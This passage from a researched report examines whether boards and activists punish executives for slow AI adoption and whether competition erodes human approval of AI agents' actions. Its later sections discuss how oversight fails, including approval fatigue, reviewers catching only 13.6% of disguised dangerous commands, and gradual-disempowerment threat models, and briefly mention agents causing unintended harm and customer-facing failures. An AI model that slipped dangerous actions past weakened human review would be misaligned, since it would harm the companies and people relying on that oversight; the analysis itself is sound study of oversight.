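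Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, they followed 510 large US companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's adoption from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business), based on the passages about AI in its annual report. For 2024, the retailer Best Buy scored 2, the delivery company FedEx 4 and Meta 5. Annual reports are more reliable than speeches or press releases because the law prohibits false statements in them, though a company can still exaggerate.

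Even in 2025, only 11% of the companies had deeply integrated AI. Another 10% were using it in production, and 18% reported no current use.

Yu and colleagues compared these scores with Tobin's Q, the valuation measure that the study of shareholder letters also used. In one analysis, they compared each company with itself over time and with all other companies in the same year. In the other, they compared it only with companies in its own sector that year. The table shows roughly how much higher or lower valuations were than at companies with a score of 1. The last column leaves out two companies whose valuations collapsed for reasons unrelated to AI.

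| AI use | Technology companies, compared with all sectors | Technology companies, compared with their own sector | Other companies, compared with their own sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploring** | 13% | −5% | 4% |
| **Pilot projects** | 14% | −3% | 2% |
| **In production** | 15% | −18% | −1% |
| **Deeply integrated** | 15% | −16% | −3% |

In the first column, technology companies that had adopted AI appear more valuable, but the premium disappears when they are compared with others in the same sector. Suppose shares in two software companies both rise 15% in a year when investors are excited about software, and only one of the companies has put AI to serious use. The adopter seems to have been rewarded if it is compared with a grocery chain whose shares have not moved, but not if it is compared with the other software company. Yu and colleagues conclude that investors gave credit for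 AI to the sector as a whole.

Each negative figure in the second column is the sum of two estimates, and the study does not test these sums. The figures are better read as the absence of a premium than as a penalty for adopting AI.

Another oddity in the first column is that technology companies that were only exploring AI had almost as large a premium as those that had rebuilt their operations around it. If investors had been paying for adoption itself, the premium should have grown with each step. Yu and colleagues mention an extreme case, the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose more than 600% after it announced it would become "NewBird AI". Dotcom name changes produced the same kind of reaction 25 years earlier.

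Some of the link between AI adoption and company value arises because valuable companies are more likely to adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's customer records to compare US public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, its workplace product, with those that did not. The median customer had a market value of about $5 billion in 2024, compared with $316 million for the median non-customer. Companies with more employees and more revenue per employee in one year were more likely to be customers in the next. The comparison understates how many companies use AI, since some non-customers may have bought a rival's product.

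Boards concerned about profits have reason to be impatient with adopters as well as laggards. Yu and colleagues found that companies outside the technology sector had profit margins about two to three percentage points lower when they were exploring AI or running pilots than when they used none, and 12.6 points higher when they had deeply integrated it. A chief executive halfway through the change could therefore look worse than one who had not started, as in the earlier example of the retailer that computerized early. But the dip is not statistically significant when the study compares companies within sectors. The 12.6-point gain is also hard to believe as an effect of AI alone, because it rests on very few companies and would mean an extra $1.26 billion in annual profit at a company with $10 billion in revenue.

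Apple is the most prominent AI laggard among the largest technology companies. From 2023 onward, it was the only one of the "Magnificent Seven" that did not get the top score for adoption. According to Yu and colleagues, its shares fell noticeably in June 2025, when the AI features at its annual developer conference disappointed investors. Investors saw Apple's caution more favorably around the end of the year, when they began to worry about an AI bubble, and its shares held up better than those of several rivals.

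Together, the price studies provide good evidence that investors reward exposure to AI, but little evidence that they reward a company for adopting it faster than similar companies. None of the studies isolates a penalty for adopting it more slowly.

### Departures that people linked to AI

A board could remove a slow executive even if the share price had not reacted. In late 2025 and 2026, several chief executives left or announced that they would leave, and the press linked their departures to AI. The table grades each case by what the public record supports.

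| Company and chief executive | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Workday, Carl Eschenbach** | The board terminated him after a long fall in the share price | Pushed out, with slowness on AI possible but unproven |
| **PayPal, Alex Chriss** | The board replaced him and criticized the pace of change | Pushed out for slow execution, but not clearly over AI |
| **Adobe, Shantanu Narayen** | He announced his departure while investors were unhappy with the returns from AI | Possibly under pressure over returns on AI |
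| **Walmart, Doug McMillon** | He retired and said a successor should lead the AI transformation | Retired |
| **Coca-Cola, James Quincey** | He became executive chairman and gave a similar explanation | Planned succession |
| **Apple, Tim Cook** | The company arranged for him to become chairman | Planned succession |

The clearest dismissal was at Workday, which sells online software for managing staff and finances and charges customers by the number of users. Workday (2026) announced on February 9 that Eschenbach was "stepping down" and that its co-founder Aneel Bhusri would return to lead it in the AI era. But the *Executive Separation Agreement and General Release of Claims* (2026), which Workday filed with regulators the same day, set out the terms of "your termination". Channel Dive, a trade publication, reported that the board had fired him without cause, meaning it did not accuse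 him of misconduct. He received $3.6 million in severance and 164,000 shares. A researcher who read only the announcement could easily have recorded his departure as voluntary.

It is much less clear that Eschenbach was slow. In the second half of 2025, Workday had bought one company that builds AI agents and another that makes conversational AI. Critics complained that its growth depended too much on acquisitions, and an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence thought Bhusri could speed up the company's own AI development. The board may have wanted AI built faster inside the company, but the share price was a simpler reason to act. Workday's shares had lost more than 40% in a year, while Oracle's had lost 11% and SAP's 25%. Boards have long dismissed executives when their company's shares trail those of its rivals by that much, whatever the technology.

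PayPal's board came closer to naming slowness as the reason when it replaced Chriss in February 2026. It criticized the "pace of change and execution", according to Trendlyne's *CEO exits surge as AI and activist boards shake up the C-suite*. The criticism was not specifically about AI, and PayPal had also reported disappointing results. Slow change and weak performance usually occur together in such cases, but boards rarely complain publicly about slow change.

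Narayen announced in March 2026 that he would step down after more than 18 years running Adobe. *The AI era is turning Corporate America into a CEO churn machine* (Zillman, 2026) attributed his departure at least partly to investors' impatience with Adobe's AI transition. Adobe's shares had fallen 25% since the start of the year, and its AI revenue had failed to impress investors. Their complaint was that AI had not yet paid off, rather than that Adobe had adopted it too late.

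There is no public evidence that Adobe's board demanded Narayen's resignation. The company had not named a successor by the end of March, which suggests a less orderly change than those at Walmart and Coca-Cola. His exit may still count as performance-induced turnover, even if he chose to leave.

AI threatened what Workday and Adobe sold, much as digital cameras threatened film. If AI agents do the work of some employees, Workday's customers need fewer licenses. If anyone can generate images from written descriptions, fewer people may pay for Adobe's design tools. Investors marked down many software companies for this reason in early 2026. Part of the fall in both companies' shares therefore reflected their exposure to AI, over which a chief executive has little control. The boards may still have blamed their chief executives for it, as Jenter and Kanaan found boards did in industry slumps.

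The departures at Walmart and Coca-Cola look quite different. Zillman reports that McMillon, by all accounts, left Walmart on his own terms. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Just One-Shotted Another CEO*, he said he could have started the next round of AI changes "but I couldn't finish". Quincey thought Coca-Cola needed "someone with the energy" to transform the whole company again, according to PYMNTS's *Coca-Cola CEO Says He Stepped Down Due to Demands of AI Transformation*.

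Quincey was 60 and had led the company for nine years. Its shares had gained about 13% that year before the announcement, and analysts had expected his successor, the chief operating officer, to get the job, according to Bloomberg's *Coca-Cola Promotes Insider to CEO as It Pushes Beyond Soda* (2025). Coca-Cola had also begun restructuring around AI before he left, so it seems unlikely that the board wanted to replace him for adopting it too slowly.

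Umoh (2026), in *Coca-Cola, Walmart, and Adobe CEO shakeups have one thing in common*, argues that all three departures show boards now want a leader who can reorganize a large company around AI. That may be how boards choose successors, but neither man's account is evidence that they punish slow AI adoption. An executive who leaves voluntarily can choose which reason to give, and making way for the AI era sounds better than being tired or wanting to retire.

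Apple is a more useful case because it seems to have been slow to adopt AI but still had good results, a combination that is hard to find. In *AI is changing the CEO's role*, Wahba (2026) noted in February that many critics thought Apple had fallen behind in AI under Cook, who was 65 and had been chief executive for 14 years. If boards punished slowness regardless of results, his job should have been in danger. Instead, Apple arranged for him to become chairman and hand over to John Ternus, who had spent 25 years at the company and led its hardware business. A board mainly worried about AI might have looked for someone with a background in it. One exceptionally profitable company cannot show what most boards would do, but the case counts against the idea that lagging in AI is enough to end a chief executive's career.

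Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after press reports about his personal relationships, and Nvidia gave no reason, according to Mills (2026), in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*. He therefore does not belong on the list, although Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI runs. Lululemon, Disney and Target also changed chief executives around this time, but Zillman does not link any of those departures to AI.

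No case so far shows that a board removed a chief executive simply for being slow to adopt AI. Workday and PayPal come closest, but weak performance could explain both.

### Shorter tenures and executives' fears

Chief executives in general have become less secure in their jobs. S&P 1500 companies appointed 168 new chief executives in 2025, the most in more than 15 years, and average tenure fell from 9.2 to 8.5 years, according to figures from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart cited by Zillman. Russell Reynolds, another recruitment firm, found a similar decline worldwide. The share of departures after only 30 to 36 months also rose sharply.

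AI is only one possible cause. Boards had put off some changes during the pandemic and were catching up. Fewer directors are now current or former chief executives, which may make boards less sympathetic. Investors have also started to compare ordinary companies with the Magnificent Seven, whose growth most cannot match.

Dirk Jenter, whose research on turnover appears earlier, told Zillman that investors "see billions being spent on AI investments" with little short-term return, and that this puts pressure on executives. On this account, a chief executive who spends heavily on AI for little return risks losing the job, and one who adopted more slowly might be safer, having spent less.

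In a poll for the software company Dataiku, 80% of chief executives thought their jobs would be at risk if AI failed at their companies by 2026, according to HCAMag's *CEOs wary of losing work due to failed AI adoption, report finds*. About 62% said their boards were pressing them for measurable results from AI.

Dataiku sells software for building and managing AI, so it benefits if executives think their jobs depend on AI. The poll question was about AI failing, which could mean that a company adopted it too slowly, bought the wrong system or suffered an accident. The poll also measured executives' fears rather than actual dismissals. Its finding that 77% expected some other chief executive to be ousted in 2026 over an AI failure provides very little information about the risk to any one of them, because a single dismissal among thousands of listed companies would have made the prediction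 correct.

These fears can still make executives hurry, even if their boards would not punish them for being slow. The poll is weak evidence about boards but somewhat better evidence that executives feel pressure to deliver something from AI.

Investors seem to want visible results more than speed for its own sake. The communications firm Edelman Smithfield surveyed more than 300 institutional investors, who ranked AI's contribution to revenue as the best way to judge a company's AI strategy. Dixon, in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*, reports that their most important reason to invest was that a company was growing faster from AI than its competitors. This standard is relative, like the speed ranking in high-frequency trading, so a company that is growing steadily with AI can still disappoint investors if its rivals are growing faster.

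### Tripadvisor, LSEG and Snap

In early 2026, activist funds began to put demands about AI in writing. Dixon quotes from or describes three of their campaigns, only one of which was mainly a complaint about slowness.

That campaign targeted Tripadvisor, whose website collects reviews of hotels and restaurants. In February the fund Starboard Value wrote that it had repeatedly told the company that "the status quo pace of change is unacceptable". Starboard wanted Tripadvisor to deploy AI faster because established companies risked losing their role in connecting customers with businesses. For example, a traveler who asks an AI assistant to find and book a hotel may never visit Tripadvisor's site.

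Starboard's letter is about as direct a complaint about slow adoption as an investor can make. But AI threatened this company's business, so a delay could have hurt it more than most. The same argument would carry less weight at a cement maker. Starboard also chose its target, as activists did in earlier campaigns, so the letter isn't evidence of how investors treat slow companies in general.

Elliott's campaign at the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) was nearly the opposite. LSEG earns much of its revenue from selling financial data, and investors feared that AI would disrupt that business. Elliott seems to have thought these fears were exaggerated. It urged the company to say more about its AI strategy and to explain how its proprietary data could help it grow. Executives could have met this demand by explaining their plans better, without adopting AI any faster.

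But a demand for better communication can create pressure to adopt. A strategy is easier to describe convincingly when the company has new products and numbers to show, and a chief executive who has promised them to investors then has to deliver. Dixon warns that companies already using AI can still attract criticism if they explain it badly. In a sample of 50 chief executives from the last quarter of 2025, 65% discussed AI in their prepared remarks to investors, often in vague terms.

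The fund Irenic Capital Management wanted Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, to make cuts. In a letter in March, the fund argued that AI "can and should replace many existing roles" and that Snap should use AI properly to earn more from its users. A month later, Snap announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and expand its use of AI.

Irenic had no power to force the change, though the sequence makes it look as if it did. Snap's founders, Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy, hold almost all the votes, and the shares that the public can buy carry none, so Irenic could not have won a proxy contest or replaced Spiegel as chief executive. Snap had also cut about 20% of its staff in 2022 and 10% in 2024, before any fund wrote to it about AI. The founders may already have been planning another round of cuts.

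The founders may also have cared about the share price, because their own wealth depends on it and because Snap pays many employees partly in shares, so a low price makes those employees harder to keep. Voting control protects a chief executive from dismissal, so if Irenic influenced the decision, it did so by persuasion or through the share price.

The three letters show what activists asked for, but Dixon does not report that any of the companies replaced its chief executive. These campaigns are therefore evidence that executives were pressured, not that they were punished.

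### How many campaigns there were

Activists ran unusually many campaigns even before demands about AI became common. In Barclays bank's *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism*, Rossman, Ferguson and Axler counted 255 campaigns worldwide in 2025, just above the previous record of 249 in 2018. In the United States, 32 chief executives resigned within a year of a campaign, up from 27 in 2024.

Barclays counted 141 US campaigns in 2025. The 32 resignations suggest that more than one target in five lost its chief executive, about twice the 11.7% that Jenter and Lewellen found at US companies in an ordinary year. The comparison is rough because some of the resignations followed campaigns that started in 2024. The result matches the earlier studies of activist campaigns, but targeting bias affects it too. Rossman and colleagues do not report how many of these campaigns concerned AI.

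Barclays counted 68 US activist campaigns in the first half of 2026, about half of its global total, as Ervine (2026) reports in *Shareholder Activism*. Its worldwide count was therefore about 136, or 272 for the year if the second half were equally busy, compared with its earlier annual count of 255. The bank Lazard counted 184 new campaigns worldwide in the same six months, according to its *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026). Doubling that gives 368, which is 44% above Barclays' 255, but most of that gap comes from the difference between the two banks' counts.

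The two banks evidently count different things. A count will be higher if it includes smaller companies, treats two funds at one company as two campaigns, or includes demands that became public only when the company settled. The academic studies of activism described earlier use another method, based mostly on Schedule 13D filings. Following one source over time is safer. Lazard's figures rose 20% from the first half of 2025, and Barclays' US figures rose 13%, so activism did increase, but much less than comparing one bank's figures with the other's suggests.

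Lazard does not give a total for campaigns involving AI, but its figures on strategy demands offer the best clue. Activists made demands about strategy in 23% of all campaigns, more than twice the historical share, and in 46% of campaigns at technology companies. Many of the strategy demands at technology companies were about their approach to AI. But technology companies were the targets of only 13% of all campaigns, or about 24 in six months. About 11 of those involved strategy, and fewer still involved AI. Some campaigns in other sectors must have mentioned AI too.

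The chance that a typical chief executive would face an activist over AI in early 2026 was therefore small, though advisers expected it to grow. In its review of the first quarter, Barclays predicted that activists would press companies to use AI sooner to cut costs, and to leave businesses that AI was likely to replace. It counted nine more resignations in that quarter that came within a year of a campaign.

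### Which way activists push

Almost all activist pressure over AI pushed companies to use more of it. David Rosewater, who leads Morgan Stanley's work on defending companies against activists, said funds commonly complain either that a company should use AI more aggressively to cut costs or that it should be more ambitious about using AI to grow. His colleague Tom Miles added that few activists had yet approached companies about spending too much on AI (Miles, Rosewater and Williams, *Activist Investors Are Holding Boards Accountable for AI Strategy*).

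If this is right, an executive takes a greater personal risk by adopting too little AI than by adopting too much. Both mistakes might cost shareholders the same amount, but an activist is likely to send a letter only to the executive who adopted too little. An executive who was unsure how much AI to use and wanted to avoid such letters would lean toward adopting too much.

Derek Zaba and Kai Liekefett, who lead the law firm Sidley's defense practice, argue in *The Flaw in the Emerging AI Activist Playbook* (2026) that activists' complaints about AI are unlikely to succeed unless the activist can also point to a broader failure of governance. Elliott's campaign at Southwest fits this argument, since it was not only about technology. The large fund managers whose votes decide contests may also hesitate to remove directors over a technology whose returns are still uncertain.

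The two views are compatible. Activists may push only for faster adoption, never slower, and still lose when they have no other complaint. If so, executives at a company with good results could probably adopt AI slowly without being punished, and slowness would mainly add to the penalty for executives already in trouble over weak results.

Morgan Stanley, Barclays, Lazard, Edelman Smithfield and Sidley all sell services to companies that face activists or fear they might, so they have a commercial reason to say that the threat is growing and that a well-advised board can handle it. Zaba and Liekefett's view is a judgment from experience, and there is no published count of AI campaigns and their results to test it against. Miles's remark is more credible in one respect, because a bank that wanted to alarm as many boards as possible would also have warned them about attacks on overspending.

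Miles expects such attacks to begin if companies cannot show what their spending on AI has earned. According to Jenter, other investors were already losing patience with companies that could not show this. A chief executive who spends heavily on AI to satisfy one activist could then face another who wants the money back, as Dan Carp did at Kodak in 2003.

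## Would the same pressure override caution with autonomous AI agents?

In the AI campaigns described so far, activist funds wanted companies to use AI sooner, save more money with it or explain it better. None of the campaigns concerned how closely people should supervise AI agents. An executive can decide how much human approval to require for AI's actions separately from whether to use AI and when to start. A bank might give agents to every department this year and still have a person approve each payment, or it might start two years later and let its agents pay bills unsupervised.

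The research on executives mainly covers the first two choices. The studies of factory computers and AI adoption measured the amount of technology that companies used, but not whether a person checked what the machines did. Knight Capital, which let its software trade without adequate checks, is the closest historical parallel to the third choice. Even proof that investors punish late adopters would not show that they punish companies for requiring human approval.

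### The executive's personal risk

A simple model with invented numbers shows when an executive who cared only about keeping the job would drop the approvals. Suppose caution raises the yearly chance of dismissal by 3 percentage points, because the company's results trail those of faster rivals. Haste exposes the company to a serious incident that caution would have prevented, such as an agent sending millions of dollars to a fraudster. Such an incident costs the executive the job half the time. Haste is the greater personal risk only if

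yearly chance of an incident × 50% > 3%

so an incident has to be more than 6% likely in a year. If it is 4% likely, haste adds 2 points to the chance of dismissal and caution adds 3, and the executive drops the approvals.

The threshold rises if every company in the industry has deployed agents in the same way. The board may then treat an incident as bad luck, as outsiders do in the herding models when two managers make the same mistake. If the chance that an incident ends in dismissal falls to 20%, haste is the greater risk only when the chance of an incident is above 15%. This assumes that boards forgive shared mistakes, which is doubtful if they punish executives for industry-wide slumps.

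If all the rivals wait, a cautious company no longer looks slow. Suppose caution then adds only half a point to the risk of dismissal, and a company that deploys alone takes all the blame for an incident:

| Situation | Added risk of dismissal from caution | Chance that an incident costs the job | Haste is the greater personal risk above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals deploy, but the executive takes the blame** | 3 points | 50% | 6% |
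| **Rivals deploy and share the blame** | 3 points | 20% | 15% |
| **Rivals wait** | 0.5 points | 50% | 1% |

The same executive could therefore hurry or wait, depending on what others do. If an incident is 5% likely, hurrying adds 1 percentage point to the risk of dismissal when everyone else has deployed, while waiting adds 3. When everyone else is waiting, hurrying adds 2.5 points and waiting adds 0.5. Executives would all hurry or all wait, and in either case none would have a reason to change. In the trading example, by contrast, each firm gained by speeding up regardless of what its rival did. Executives would keep waiting only if going first didn't bring them a large reward, such as a much higher share price.

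The calculation counts harm only to the executive. Suppose the approvals cost the company $20 million a year, and an incident would cost shareholders $1 billion and other people $3 billion. Shareholders should want the approvals if they prevent an incident that is more than 2% likely. Counting everyone's losses lowers that threshold to 0.5%. The executive would keep the approvals only above 6%, or above 15% where blame is shared. Doubling the harm to outsiders would change the executive's decision only if it also made dismissal more likely. Greater harm sometimes does, and the deaths at Boeing probably did.

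Both main inputs could be far from the truth. Research on data breaches did not find that chief executives became more likely to leave afterwards, so an executive may lose the job after an incident much less than half the time. If the chance were only 5%, the first threshold would be 60%, and an executive would hardly ever have a personal reason to fear moving too fast. Caution might also add almost nothing to the risk of dismissal at a company with good results. Apple's chief executive suffered no visible penalty for lagging in AI, and even a major tariff cut raised dismissals by only about 2 points. The model also leaves out severance pay, legal liability and conscience.

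### Whether competition wears caution down

The penalty for caution is fixed in the model, but some AI researchers expect competition to increase it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection applies to AI systems because they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread more than others. Companies adopt the systems that perform best, and Hendrycks thinks those will often be the ones with the fewest constraints.

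Hendrycks illustrates this with an explicitly hypothetical story about how human oversight disappears. At first, people check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money, and the company removes them without anyone deciding that safety is unimportant. The company then gives the system vaguer goals and more powers, such as access to bank accounts. Companies that refuse to do the same lose ground to those that agree.

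Hendrycks's historical evidence is about how developers build AI. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and developers accepted that this made them harder to understand in exchange for greater capability. This shows that developers can choose performance over a safety property, but Deep Blue's methods could not have produced a modern language model. A company that requires approval for its agents' payments gives up some speed but can still use the best model available.

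In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to companies. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, suppliers and much else. A company that kept strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. They add that companies will stop training people for work that AI may soon do. If so, a company that wanted to keep human approval could eventually run short of people able to judge what they were approving.

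The argument depends on how large the disadvantage would be and how soon it would appear, but they estimate neither. Competition can take decades to drive out weaker companies, though executives may copy a successful rival long before they lose to it. The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If agents still make expensive mistakes that people can catch, competition should favor the companies that keep requiring human approval.

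The opposing case is that organizations change slowly, however good the technology is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags far behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous, largely because of safety concerns.

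If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a company that starts a year late is not as far behind as its critics think, because its rivals will spend much of that year reorganizing. They accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they object to resistance that blocks real improvements, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Slow organizational change does more to protect companies that adopt AI late than to preserve human approval of what AI agents do. A company needs years to retrain its staff and redesign its work around AI, but it can often stop requiring approvals in an afternoon by changing a setting. Companies could therefore adopt AI as gradually as Kapoor and colleagues expect and still drop human approval as quickly as Hendrycks fears.

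### What delay costs

Software is a good place to measure what companies lose by delaying adoption, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools. It covered three kinds of tool: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

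The gains shrank at each step toward a finished product. A developer who had adopted all three kinds of tool produced, on average:

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| **Lines of code** | 17.3 times as much |
| **Commits (saved sets of changes)** | 2.8 times |
| **Pull requests (changes submitted for review)** | 2.5 times |
| **Projects worked on** | 1.5 times |
| **Releases** | 1.3 times |

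An executive who looked only at the 180% rise in coding activity could overestimate the risk of waiting a year, because releases rose much less. A rival that used to make ten releases a year would now make thirteen. Customers had not clearly rewarded the extra releases, either. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

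Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review the code and manage the release. They estimate how well AI output can substitute for this human effort and find that it substitutes poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. The meaning of that number is easier to see in a simplified version of their model with one stage of coding, one of human review and equal weight on each:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

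The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Code, review and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and review stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output never exceeds 1.26.

This suggests that companies lose less by adopting late than the headline figures imply, but it also gives executives more reason to cut back human approval. In the simplified model, a company with unlimited code that doubled its review capacity would raise output to 2.52, twice what it could achieve by writing more code alone. The fastest way to get twice as much code through is to let AI review it or to skip review. As agents produce more, further gains will therefore come increasingly from speeding up or removing the steps that require human approval.

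The study did not cover software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, and it measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Generative AI is also most advanced in software, so the estimates may not hold in other fields. Nor could the study measure the experience companies gain by adopting early, which late adopters cannot buy.

### How companies supervised agents in 2026

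Surveys differ on how much human approval companies have kept. Zapier, which sells automation software, asked executives how their companies supervise AI. About 26% said people approve every action they feasibly can, 29% said people approve most actions, and 30% said people step in only when the stakes are high. The other 15% reported no human approval. By this count, people still approved most AI actions at more than half of the companies.

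But many companies had recently given up some of that control. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their companies now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and about 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. While 84% claimed they could see how AI used their systems and data, only 49% could audit every action an agent took.

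Some evidence points toward more caution, however. The news site VentureBeat surveyed its readers in July and August 2026 about letting AI agents change live software, where mistakes can disrupt a company's customers. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that in July, 75% of companies using autonomous agents either allowed some changes without human review or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%, and the share expecting to keep human review had risen from 20% to 42%.

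Few companies can have changed their policies that much in a month. The two surveys questioned different groups of volunteers, and the August one had only 140 respondents. Still, the drop was larger among respondents with the final say over buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so a change in who answered does not easily explain it. Of the companies that test their AI before releasing it, 61% said that an agent or feature had passed those tests in the past year and then caused a failure that affected customers. These failures may have made companies more cautious, but the survey did not establish that they did.

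If they did, companies were learning from their own mistakes, which the erosion argument tends to leave out. In Hendrycks's story, long periods pass without a correction, but most of these companies had not gone a year without one. Competition may weaken the approvals that guard against rare disasters while leaving in place those that catch frequent errors.

Controls also cause delays that executives can see. In an IBM survey of 1,667 senior executives, 75% said governance, risk or compliance had held up action based on AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. A survey by the accounting firm EY found that 41% of organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and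 recover from them.

None of these surveys covered board or investor pressure to remove approvals. Zorz quotes a simpler explanation from Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, who said that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow" that made an agent useful. He added that companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. Convenience alone could therefore explain much of what looks like competitive pressure.

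It is also often unclear who would take the blame for an incident. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group, in which 37% said responsibility for AI decisions was unclear or inconsistent. Where AI was highly integrated, 85% reported clear responsibility or formal governance, compared with 26% where companies were still exploring it. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for the result, and the head of security for the agent's limits. If boards agree, the chief executive would be blamed only after those two, and so would risk less personally by adopting agents too quickly.

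### Whether human approval prevents mistakes

An approval protects a company only if the person giving it pays attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users get so many requests for permission that they stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also lose practice at the work, so they are less able to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, writing that as a machine does more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared to take over when it fails.

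Software developers seem to supervise agents quite loosely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of those surveyed said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring. The figures add up to more than 100% because developers vary their approach with the task. A quarter said their attention was limited or had declined over time. One developer thought following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using one.

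Anthropic's tests of its coding agent, Claude Code, suggest that requiring human approval can be very weak protection. People caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions without asking the user, caught 89%. Anthropic also cited data from real use showing serious unintended harm in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones, though people may keep manual approval for their riskier work. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for many subscribers. Anthropic benefits if customers trust its agent to work alone, and the test covered only one kind of disguised command, so its results may not apply to other mistakes.

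If approvals catch so few incidents, keeping them barely changes the risk the executive weighs. Suppose agents running without approvals have a 10% chance of causing a serious incident each year. Reviewers who stop 13.6% of incidents would lower that chance by 1.4 percentage points, well below the 6-point threshold, so the executive would drop the approvals. Reviewers who stop 80% would lower it by 8 points, and the executive would keep the approvals unless blame was shared. A company that wants its approvals to survive competition therefore needs reviewers who stop far more than 13.6% of incidents.

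One way is to ask for fewer approvals. If agents take 1,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review properly, the company needs about four full-time reviewers. If it requires approval only for the 50 actions that would be hardest to undo, one person can review them in less than two hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of arrangement, with human decisions at set points that depend on how risky and reversible an action is. Developers and companies can relax the requirements once agents have proved reliable.

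This resembles the process Hendrycks fears, in which a good record leads to fewer checks. Whether reducing checks is safe depends on how much the record proves. An agent that makes a serious error once in 10,000 actions has only about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without one, so a clean record of that length is good evidence against such a fault. But an agent that makes a disastrous error once in a million actions has a 97% chance of completing the same trial without one. At 1,000 actions a day, its first disastrous error would come after about three years on average, by which time the company might have removed its approvals and replaced its chief executive.

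People may also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, summarized in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. A survey that counts approvals would make these users look less cautious, even if they caught more mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight consists of artificial tests or theory, so nobody yet knows which kind of supervision works best in ordinary companies.

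### OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that develop AI face similar pressure, and two have had public conflicts over who could restrain whom. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the company, so investors had no vote. But more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

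People involved disagree about whether the speed of OpenAI's work contributed to Altman's firing. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that the board had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI had hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said two months later that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes. If Toner is right, candor and speed are hard to separate, because directors need reliable information about safety to judge how fast the company should go.

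On either account, the board did not punish Altman for being slow. The case is more useful as evidence of how far a board can restrain an executive. OpenAI's directors had unusual legal independence from investors, but they could not run a company whose staff was about to leave for a partner company. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A board that wanted to slow down a popular chief executive at another AI company might face the same threat of losing its staff, whatever its formal powers.

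Anthropic came under pressure from a customer, the US government, after seeking assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

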